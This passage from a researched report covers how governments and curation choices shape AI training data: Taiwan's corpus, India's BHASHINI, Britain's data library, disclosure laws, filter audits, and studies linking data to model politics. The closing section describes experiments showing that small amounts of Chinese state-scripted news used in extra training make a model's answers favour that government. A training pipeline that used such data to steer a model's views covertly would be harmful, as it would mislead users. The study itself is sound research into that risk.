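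Taiwan releases the texts under two licences. One allows any use, and the other allows only AI training, for material that an agency doesn't want to open completely. Under the second, developers must name the source, label a model's output as AI-generated, and avoid output that closely resembles the original or damages its market.

The corpus's terms of use require applicants from any country to describe their project, their model and the kinds of text they need. The operators aim to decide within seven working days and may give priority to applicants who have contributed text. They can cut off a user who has unlawful or improper purposes, and the user must then stop using the downloaded material. The terms make developers responsible for harms such as disinformation and discrimination, but they don't require a model to take an official position. China's rules for training text, by contrast,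 include a test of socialist core values.

Private suppliers had provided only 111 of the corpus's 7,161 datasets, or 1.6%, in October 2026, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026). The digital minister had appealed to publishers and e-book platforms in September to license their work for free. Wang Jung-wen, who chairs the publisher Yuan-Liou, replied that asking writers and publishers to donate copyright was useless. Lee Po-feng of the Open Culture Foundation, which promotes open data, said that nobody would listen to such an appeal. His foundation had helped a small training project get text by offering a one-off payment, a two-year limit on use and early access to the finished model.

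Developers in Taiwan who collect text without permission risk prosecution. In July 2025 a doctoral student at National Taiwan University shared a free dataset of traditional Chinese containing 140,000 articles from the Central News Agency. The agency filed a criminal complaint, and the student settled, apologised and took the entire dataset down. Taiwan's copyright law does not clearly exempt AI training, whereas laws in Japan and Singapore do under certain conditions. Some lawyers want a similar exemption, but the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin thinks that developers should pay and that the government should set an example.

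This dispute affects what the corpus contains. Novelists, newspapers and publishers hold much of the writing that criticises the government or describes life outside it, and they have the most to lose from giving it away. A budget for licences would probably make the corpus less official in tone. By December three private suppliers had won awards, including a Taiwanese Hokkien television channel that gave transcripts of its programmes, which are closer to everyday speech than anything in a ministry's archive.

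### Recording languages that have little text

India has a harder problem, because many of its languages have almost no digital text to release. BHASHINI, a division of the government's Digital India programme, builds translation and speech tools and the data behind them. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, described the early work in a speech reported in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). Fieldworkers visited places where people spoke languages with little data and showed them pictures. People described the pictures aloud and translated their descriptions. This gave BHASHINI recordings paired with translations, which developers could use to train a first model.

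The pictures also influence what the data contains. Someone looking at a market stall will name vegetables and perhaps haggle over a price, but is unlikely to use legal vocabulary or argue about religion. Such data is fine for a first speech recogniser, which needs recordings of many voices saying ordinary things, but far too limited for a model meant to reflect what speakers of the language think.

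BHASHINI now relies mainly on voluntary contributions and on collecting data for particular services, such as telephone lines and job searches. Nag said that people give more once they see a benefit. A language without data can therefore get stuck, because people have little reason to contribute until there is a useful service, and building one requires data. Languages that already have both keep gaining. The police patrols that followed their own records had a similar feedback problem.

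State governments can break the deadlock by paying or campaigning. Several now run collection drives with BHASHINI, some paid and some unpaid, and Goa's chief minister launched one for Konkani, the state's official language. Goa's language law recognises Konkani in the Devanagari script, which Hindi also uses, but many Goan Catholics write it in the Roman alphabet and have campaigned for equal status. Transcribers therefore have to make a political choice between the two scripts, and a model trained on their transcripts will tend to write in the one they pick.

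For India as a whole, BHASHINI started with the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of the constitution. The list reflects decades of political bargaining as well as numbers of speakers. It includes Sanskrit, which fewer than 25,000 people named as their mother tongue in 2011, but not Bhili, which had more than 10 million speakers. Bhili speakers mostly belong to tribal communities spread over several states, none of which has Bhili as its main language. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs has since started a separate translation programme, Adi Vaani, which includes Bhili. Nag also wants to record the stories of the Lepcha, a small Himalayan people, which he says "are being lost because they are expressed only verbally" (Webindia123, *Data is the oil for AI models*, 2026).

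Google funds Project Vaani, in which the Indian Institute of Science records people describing pictures in their own words. The researchers choose districts instead of starting from the official list of languages, and in the first 80 districts they recorded speakers of more than 50 languages. Google's funding weakens the claim that markets ignore such languages, although a company that gives data away for research or goodwill could stop whenever its priorities change.

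### Small children and connected records in Britain

Britain's National Data Library is meant mainly for finding and linking public data. The government is turning data.gov.uk, its existing catalogue, into a single gateway, and has set aside more than £100 million for the Library. *About the National Data Library* says the new site offers curated collections of open data "in high demand". Choosing data by demand is sensible for a public service, but it favours people who already know what data exists and how they could use it.

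Britain's National Data Library launched publicly in June 2026 alongside the Early Years Kickstarter, a project on how well young children are prepared for school. Wray, in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, treats the two as one launch, while O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, calls the project technically separate. Five other kickstarters came earlier, with *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update published in January. One concerns local needs for social care, and another would use legal data from the National Archives to advise small businesses.

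Ministers started with young children because the government had promised to raise the share of five-year-olds in England who reach a "good level of development" from about two-thirds to 75% by 2028. It was also funding a network of family centres. A health visitor (a nurse who sees families with babies) and a nursery worker may notice the same problem, but neither learns of the other's concern because both keep their notes on paper. The pilot areas include Liverpool City Region Combined Authority, Leeds and the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham.

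The project is supposed to find out what would help before anyone builds a large database. The minister, Ian Murray, held a round table the day before the launch. The Institute of Health Visiting's *iHV helps shape new early years data policy at ministerial roundtable* (2026) records that the institute's chief executive and a professor of maternal health attended to speak for health visiting. In its announcement, *Faster support for children to get school ready*, the government also invites councils, childcare providers and parents to join. According to Government Transformation's *Data sharing to be explored to improve school readiness*, officials may create a new collection from information held by councils, health visitors and teachers, and host it on the Library.

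Like other administrative data, such a collection would contain more about families who use services often than about those who avoid them or move frequently. A model that predicts which children need help could then wrongly classify children with few records as not needing it. The records would matter much less for a general language model, since the project is meant to connect services and the records contain little about anyone's opinions.

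People's consent will affect what Britain's National Data Library can contain. The government commissioned ten online focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025, and Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) found that participants wanted to know who could have which data and for what purpose. The sample was too small to measure national opinion, but earlier experience suggests similar concerns. In 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data after the National Health Service announced a plan to collect records from family doctors, and the plan stalled. Opt-outs protect the people who use them but make the data less representative, because people who distrust the state are unlikely to resemble everyone else.

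*The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), from October, includes a promise of updates at least every six months and a request for comments from users. Outsiders can therefore see the choices better than in most such programmes, though commenting on a list gives them less influence than being able to change it.

Another British scheme covers text and pictures for training models. Unlike Taiwan's ministry, several national museums and Kew Gardens are testing ways to sell AI developers licences to their digitised collections. They are doing so through a Creative Content Exchange, which the government planned to have running as a pilot by summer 2026. Curators' descriptions of objects contain judgements about history and empire, so this small scheme could affect how a model describes Britain more than the early years data would.

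### American laboratory data

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, directing the Department of Energy to build a platform on which scientists could train AI models and run automated experiments. The platform would use what the order described as the world's largest collection of federal scientific datasets. The department runs 17 national laboratories, whose data include materials measurements, genetic sequences, and results from fusion experiments and supercomputer simulations.

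The order covers open scientific data, data that federal agencies curate, proprietary data and synthetic data from the Energy Department's computers, all subject to the rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property. It does not set a fixed list of datasets, but gave the energy secretary 120 days to identify the first datasets and models, and to plan how to bring in more from other agencies, universities and approved companies. Outside researchers have to pass vetting and meet security standards, so access is often limited to selected partners rather than open to the public.

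Six fields have priority: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The order links them to national security and "energy dominance". Much of this research would be hard to fund privately because its benefits are distant or hard for investors to capture. The same argument supports recording Konkani. But the list also follows the administration's industrial policy and omits climate change.

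A government can shape the record as much by neglecting a subject as by collecting data on it. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of weather disasters that each cost at least a billion dollars. The record survived because Climate Central, a non-profit research group, later took it over and had the money and skill to continue it.

Laboratory measurements, like the factory readings in China's programme, contain no political views, so the Genesis Mission is more likely to affect what AI systems are good at than the values they express. If it succeeds, a researcher working on reactor design will have far better tools than one studying rural poverty, which could influence the problems people try to solve. A test of model values would not detect this change in capability.

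### When a ministry describes the country

The main objection to state direction is that a ministry's agenda could become a model's default picture of a country. Official writing tends to describe a policy from the point of view of the people who carry it out. Some of the texts that won awards for Taiwan's city governments were accounts of their own achievements in office. A resident's complaint that a new road ruined the neighbourhood is less likely to appear in such a document, or may appear only as an objection that officials answered.

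The request for a Taiwanese viewpoint is also hard to meet because people in Taiwan disagree about what Taiwan is. In long-running surveys by National Chengchi University, about three in ten call themselves both Taiwanese and Chinese, and about six in ten call themselves only Taiwanese. A corpus can include both groups, but if officials see it as a defence against Chinese influence, as TechNews reports in its summary of a *Nikkei Asia* article, they may be slow to notice that one group is missing.

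Several things limit the danger in Taiwan. The corpus adds text without excluding any, developers can ignore it, and voters can replace the government that chose the categories. It is also only about 0.1% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data, though it would have more influence in midtraining. The environment ministry's dominance of the corpus will probably affect a model's knowledge and style more than its opinions.

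These limits are weakest for small languages. If a state campaign produces nearly all the digital material in a language, the model has little else, such as newspapers, novels or forum arguments, to offset the official choice of script, dialect and topic. Companies also have the least reason to pay for data in these languages, so they have both the strongest case for public money and the greatest risk of an official monopoly. One answer is for the state to pay for the recordings but let somebody else choose the speakers and subjects. Some communities go further and demand control of their own language data.

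There is no public evidence that anyone has tested whether any of the four programmes changed a model's values. At its December event, MODA presented three users of the corpus: Twinkle AI, which trained small language models; a company that built a customer-service system for finance; and another that trained models for law, security and finance. 報新聞 reports that Twinkle AI improved its models' handling of Taiwanese language and culture, but gives no test scores. BHASHINI's figure of more than 24 million daily inferences (single runs of a model) measures use, not changes in values.

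The nearest Taiwanese test, from 2024, predates the corpus. The science council compared an 8-billion-parameter version of TAIDE with Meta's Llama models on translation in both directions, essays, letters and summaries. The Control Yuan reports that TAIDE scored far above the Llama 3 model of the same size and close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The developers had built TAIDE by further training that smaller Llama model, so this is roughly a before-and-after comparison. It suggests that local text and tuning can make a model much more useful in Taiwan. However, the council was evaluating its own project, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the tuning.

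India has better evidence on speech. With BHASHINI's support, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras collected IndicVoices, a 2024 dataset of 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people. They used it to train what they described as the first speech recogniser to cover all 22 of India's scheduled languages. They tested how accurately it transcribed speech, which is the right test for a speech recogniser but does not measure values.

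A direct test for Taiwan would cost fairly little. Researchers could continue training three copies of one open model, one on the full corpus, one on the corpus with the environment ministry's share cut to a tenth, and one on the same amount of ordinary traditional Chinese text from the web. They could then ask each copy the same questions about identity, government and disputed policies. Norway's national library has already run a similar comparison with its own collections. Differences between the answers of the full-corpus and web-text models would show the effect of choosing official sources, and the model trained on less environmental text would show how much of that effect depended on one ministry.

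## What dataset documentation and corpus audits show

The supplier of every dataset in Taiwan's corpus is listed, so anyone can see that one ministry provided more than half the text. Most training data has no such record. Researchers can ask developers to document who chose the data and why, or they can look for evidence by counting what is in a finished corpus.

### Questions for dataset builders

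*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Electronics makers supply one with every component, even a capacitor, listing its operating characteristics and test results. The paper's questions for datasets range from why the dataset was built to how it is maintained, and they are worded to require more than a yes or no.

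Gebru and colleagues ask dataset builders to state in a datasheet which organisation they worked for and who paid, including any government agency. If the dataset is a sample, the builders should describe how they drew it, including any sampling probabilities. If it is unrepresentative, they should explain why, for example because somebody withheld part of the material. They should also say whether they kept the raw data, since nobody can check or reverse a filter without it. Honest answers would supply much of what a statistician needs to correct a biased sample. But the builders are describing their own work, and Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

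Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a similar form for collections of speech and writing. It opens with a "curation rationale", which states which texts the builders included and what their goals were. Bender and Friedman call the person who picks the documents, search terms or interviewees the curator. One of their worked examples is a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets, made for research on detecting hate speech. The researchers had gathered search terms from feminist Facebook groups and then added others by intuition. A reader who knows that can guess which kinds of abuse the collection covers well.

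The form has fixed entries for the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class of the people who wrote the texts and of the people who labelled them. It lists the demographics of the curators, who decided whose words to include, only as an example of what might go under "Other".

*Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying the history of existing datasets, including how and why people built them and whose values influenced what they collected. This takes far more work than filling in a form, but it doesn't depend on the builders having written down their reasons.

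### What builders leave out

*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman et al., 2021) examines 114 papers that introduced computer vision datasets. The researchers who created the datasets valued efficiency over care, universal coverage over context, and work on models over work on data. They presented themselves as impartial and seldom discussed how their own position might have affected their choices. Those papers are now old and concern images, but text researchers had similar habits. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two language-technology conferences, in 2009 and 2015, in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

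Later surveys found more documentation, with gaps in the same places. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four hosting sites. Builders most often documented the intended uses, then the motivation, and least often how they had collected and processed the data. The motivation sections are less encouraging than they look, because the stated purpose is often just a reason for other people to use the dataset. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Builders had completed every section for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

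Commercial developers have become more secretive. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the criteria between those years, which may explain part of the drop. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

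Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. For models released earlier, companies have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

The template is mostly an inventory. Developers give the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, would include both Taiwan's 6.5 billion tokens and all of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of that type, such as text or images. They would therefore have to name Taiwan's corpus only if they used less than about 217 billion tokens of public text, which is very little by current standards. For text they scraped themselves,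 developers list the top 10% of web domains by volume, with a lighter rule for small companies.

The Commission's template does not require developers to explain why they picked a source. It does require a general description of how they kept out illegal content, but "illegal" could mean images of child abuse or, under China's dataset standards, criticism of the socialist system. Some of the first completed summaries came from the Swiss team behind Apertus and from Hugging Face, for its small model SmolLM3. Both had already documented their data in detail, so Europeans learned little from the summaries.

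California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the data was collected and whether the developer paid for it. Two topics come closer to requiring developers to give their reasons than anything in the European template. Developers must explain what the data does for the system, and whether and why they cleaned or processed it. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and a developer could probably explain the cleaning with a phrase like "to improve quality".

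The summaries published so far are vague. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and that collection began around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups. If either company had used a ministry's corpus, these headings wouldn't reveal it. The law also exempts national security, military and defence systems that only a federal body can use, so a government's own models may not be covered at all.

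xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. It also says that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The state replies that it is asking for facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where a bias might come from. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. That was not a ruling that the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November, when one judge asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court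 had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

AB 2013 sets no penalty itself, though the state could probably enforce it through consumer protection law. Even developers that fully complied would mostly describe what went into their models. Researchers would need to compare the text before and after filtering to learn what was removed and who wrote it.

### Pages lost to a list of bad words

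"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, examines C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google made from a single month of Common Crawl. Google dropped any page containing a word from a public list of about 400 obscene or offensive words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this rule for comparison.

The list removed about 8% of pages. When the team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were among those most strongly associated with removal. In the samples of removed pages that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

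The list's removal rates differed even more by dialect. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a statistical model that other researchers had built from American tweets and census data on the neighbourhoods the tweets came from. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Gold and colleagues' profanity filter removed about 1% of their German pages, but even a total that small could still include a large share of one group's pages.

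African American English is scarce in C4 mainly because of who publishes web pages, how formally they write there and which sites Common Crawl visits, not because of the list. Pages in that dialect made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and by these removal rates they would have been only about 0.11% without the list. The dialect model may also miss people who write differently on a web page than in a tweet.

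C4 also shows some state influence. Its largest single website was Google's collection of patents, which exist because patent offices require inventors to describe their inventions.

### School newspapers and the quality filter

Word lists are crude, and developers increasingly use classifiers that score a page's quality. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from a reference set of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The more a page resembled the reference set, the more likely OpenAI was to include it. OpenAI also included some low-scoring pages at random.

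In "Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing scores well on OpenAI's quality filter. They collected about 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, because the students were of similar age and wrote for a similar purpose in known places. They scored the articles with their own reconstruction of the filter and matched each school to official statistics on its students and its ZIP code. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher.

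The filter gave higher scores to writing by students at richer schools, a pattern that took census data to notice. These scores don't show that the students wrote better, because high scores did not go with other signs of quality. The filter didn't separate factually reliable news sites from unreliable ones, and its scores didn't predict literary acclaim. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that calling any corpus high-quality involves a judgement about whose language is good. The study doesn't show that the filter responds to wealth itself, since richer schools may cover different subjects, but either way their students' writing is more likely to be used to train the model.

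Li Lucy and colleagues extended this kind of audit in 2024 with the AboutMe dataset. They collected 10.3 million passages in which website owners describe themselves, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters over the sites. Some quality classifiers filtered largely by topic. Software for identifying English sometimes failed to recognise English text by writers from certain parts of the world.

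Developers have since tried gentler methods, such as Apertus's separate toxicity thresholds for each language. For its Nemotron-CC corpus, NVIDIA had a language model rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia. This keeps some of the information in a badly written page but probably loses the writer's dialect and tone. Olmo 3's classifier learned largely from chatbot and question-and-answer text, so it rewards a different style from the one OpenAI's classifier rewarded.

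Unlike these audits, "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" (2023) measured what filtering does to a model. Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. Removing toxic pages made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. They did not test the models' political opinions.

### Comparing political stances in data and models

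Ceron and colleagues studied political opinions and found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those of models, which is the most direct evidence from ordinary corpora. They chose three families of open models whose training data did not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They sampled documents uniformly at random from each dataset, aiming for 500,000 from Olmo 3's pretraining data and 200,000 from the others, except for the small preference-tuning set, which they used in full. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and any text not in English.

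Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral, where neutral covered both centrist and non-political text. A left or right label overrode a neutral one, and if one model's label was left and the other's was right, Gemma's was used.

| Training data | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
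| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 preference tuning | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere, and errors by the two labelling models may have made the gap look smaller than it is. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, the pair correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often labelling the rest neutral. When the pair labelled an article left or right, it was correct about four times in five. The test set had 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but at these error rates the pair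 would have reported about 1.4.

False positives are a bigger worry. The pair gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, because the pair gave such labels to only 6% of all the documents in Dolma 3. The second validation set can't be used to measure that rate, because all 145 of its documents leaned left or right. If the pair mislabelled just 2% of neutral pages, nearly a third of the "political" documents in Dolma 3 would be mistakes, and nobody knows whether they would be labelled left or right.

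As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 well-known news outlets in the three pretraining and midtraining sets that record web addresses. Between 80% and 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were classed as left-leaning. The researchers say the check does not use a classifier, but they restricted it to documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

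The labels also follow American politics. The instructions defined left as favouring Democratic or progressive views and right as favouring Republican or conservative ones, though India's ruling party was a common topic in the data.

### From documents to a correlation

For the comparison with models, Ceron and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label each document's stance on eight broad policies. With S documents in support and O opposed, the dataset's score is

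stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the Pile sample, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, a net score of 0.54 (supporting minus opposing documents, divided by their total). For restrictive migration policy, 459 supported it and 533 opposed it, a score of −0.07. On 200 test documents, about 78% of GPT-5.4 mini's support and oppose labels were correct, and it found about 84% of the stances present. Two human annotators of these documents agreed well on environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately on budget cuts and debt (0.48).

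The models' own stances came from the 239 voting-advice statements. The 0.88 figure is the average of seven correlations, each between one model's eight scores and those of one dataset. Five of the seven are for versions of Olmo 3, so most of the average comes from one family of models. Those five range from 0.91 to 0.96, and Falcon2's is 0.88. Pythia's is 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because it gave so many invalid answers.

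With only eight policies, the interval is wide even for Falcon2, running from 0.46 to 0.98. The scoring also makes high correlations easy to get. The left usually supports four of the policies, such as welfare, and usually opposes the other four, such as strict migration rules. A corpus and a model that both lean left will therefore tend to score positive on one group and negative on the other. Suppose a corpus leans left by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the policies in each group, and a model leans left by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.67, even though the model leans least where the corpus leans most.

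The result also does not show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so if Falcon2's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88, they must correlate with the Pile's at between 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon2's developers did not use the Pile. A model that had learned the stances common in published English from any source would produce the same figures.

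All three labelling models learned from large collections of text. If they have come to treat mildly left-leaning positions as neutral, they would miss more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, as they did on the news articles. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't establish that changing the data would change the model. They cite a 2025 study by Shanshan Xu and colleagues that found a similarly strong link on a wider set of issues, drawn from 32 US Supreme Court cases, but that link is also a correlation.

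### Different curation, similar politics

The similarity between the corpora is a problem for the correlation, but it is also the study's most interesting result. The Pile combines 22 hand-picked sources, including court opinions, patents and medical papers, while RefinedWeb consists of filtered web pages. Their builders worked separately and chose very different material, yet the two corpora have almost the same political leanings. The match doesn't depend on how the policies are scored, and the correlation between the two corpora is still about 0.98 when recalculated from the published document counts with every policy scored by how far it leans left. Across all four pretraining and midtraining sets, the average correlation is 0.96.

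The Pile and RefinedWeb differed from both of Olmo 3's datasets in how strongly they favoured international cooperation and opposed free-market policies. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation can change the strength of a stance but mostly leaves its direction unchanged.

This can be consistent with the audits of C4 and the school newspapers, because a filter can discard most of a dialect without changing the overall balance of opinion. Pages in African American English were so rare in C4 that removing them all would hardly have changed the average stance on welfare, even if their writers had all agreed about it. The loss can still matter a great deal to people who write in that dialect.

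The finding limits how much political effect to expect from ordinary choices about web text. The developers of these corpora wanted useful English rather than particular opinions, and most of them drew on the same public web. None of the corpora was state-directed, although web data does include some text from state media. A government that rejects whole news sites for their politics is selecting text by opinion, and these four corpora can't show what effect that would have because their developers didn't do it.

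Olmo 3's set of example answers departed further from the common pattern than any other dataset. It had over six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and its stances on five of the eight policies were significantly stronger than those in the earlier data. The set takes up 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for the pretraining data.

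## State-controlled media in the answers of commercial models

Governments had already shaped some of the web text in those corpora, although the developers who collected it did not work for a government. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts examined an early example in "Censorship of Online Encyclopedias" (2021). They compared word embeddings from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, and Baidu Baike, which its Chinese owner has to censor. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. "Democracy" was closer to words such as "stability" in the Wikipedia embeddings and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu embeddings.

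Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings in a program that rated the tone of news headlines. The program rated headlines about elections and freedom more positively with Wikipedia's embeddings, and headlines about surveillance and the Communist Party more positively with Baidu's. The two encyclopedias also have different contributors, so censorship may not explain the whole difference.

Both researchers later joined a team that looked for a similar effect in chatbots. The team's paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), reports six studies, five of them on China.

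### Official text in a public corpus

The team began with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts. These articles appeared in both commercial and Party newspapers. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers searched for passages from both collections in the 189.5 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public training corpus that comes from Common Crawl.

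The researchers counted two documents as a match if enough of their five-word sequences overlapped. The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no shared sequences and 1 means the same sequences in the same proportions. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. For pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

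About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents with political keywords, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, reports the highest rate for documents about plenums of the Party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

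A match usually means a shared passage, not a reprinted article. Many of the matched pages were jumbles of unrelated content, and only 12% came from a website the team could identify as a government or news site. The websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer were among the ten with the most matches. A developer who removed every known government and news site from the corpus would therefore still keep most of the matching text.

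Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own website by 41 to 1. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copied passages for the matches but only original pages for Wikipedia. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

The search finds text that the state added, but it can't count the articles that censors deleted or journalists never dared to write. These omissions also change the balance of what remains.

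### Phrases that models know by heart

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in their models' output. They used a statistical procedure to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 typical of other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning one ending into the other required changing less than 40% of the characters.

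The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as for ordinary phrases. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones in CulturaX, where 6% of state openings had only one recorded ending, compared with 44% of ordinary openings. This is evidence against the explanation that official slogans are just easy to guess.

Many of the memorised phrases are slogans, such as the formula telling officials to be guided by "Xi Jinping Thought". A model could have learned these from a speech or a foreign scholar's article, so the researchers also tested random three-sentence passages from scripted articles printed in many newspapers. Commercial models could complete some of those too. The test does not measure whether a model agrees with the text it has memorised.

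### Extra training on scripted news

To test how text from state-controlled media affects a model, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Its original training data contained very little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state media. They trained one copy on scripted news; a second on other articles from the same controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length; and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. All three then received the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the three copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received only the post-training.

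After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training used no more than 3.3 million tokens, whereas Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion. The other Chinese news and the ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but had weaker effects than the scripted news.

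The 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Some of the changes were large. The researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, comparing the original model with versions trained on 64,000 additional examples. The original model and the version trained on web pages said it is. The version trained on other news called the system a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news said China is a democratic country. A single answer can mislead, however. Asked whether local elections are fair, the web-page model was about as positive as the scripted-news model, and it wrongly described a multi-party system.

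The effect partly carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed somewhat. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1. Translating the post-training instructions into Chinese made the effect smaller, so post-training in the right language can undo part of it.

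An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that a commercial model learns from a vast mixture that contains a little propaganda and also some critical text, whereas a small model trained on almost nothing but propaganda will of course change its answers. The researchers replied that official text is not such a small part of what a corpus contains about Chinese leaders, and that their model went through post-training after the propaganda. But they accepted the main point, and added that text from late in training tends to have more influence. The experiment is closer to midtraining on a state corpus than to ordinary pretraining. Its best evidence is the comparison between the models trained on the two kinds of news, because both had the same amount of late training on similar subjects.

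### The same question in Chinese and English

A model that has learned from Chinese state media should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, because its answers draw most heavily on text in the language of the question. The team registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5. They asked questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader or whether a parliament represents the people. They translated each answer into the other language so readers could compare the pair in one language without knowing which was the original.

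Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, they did so 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing.

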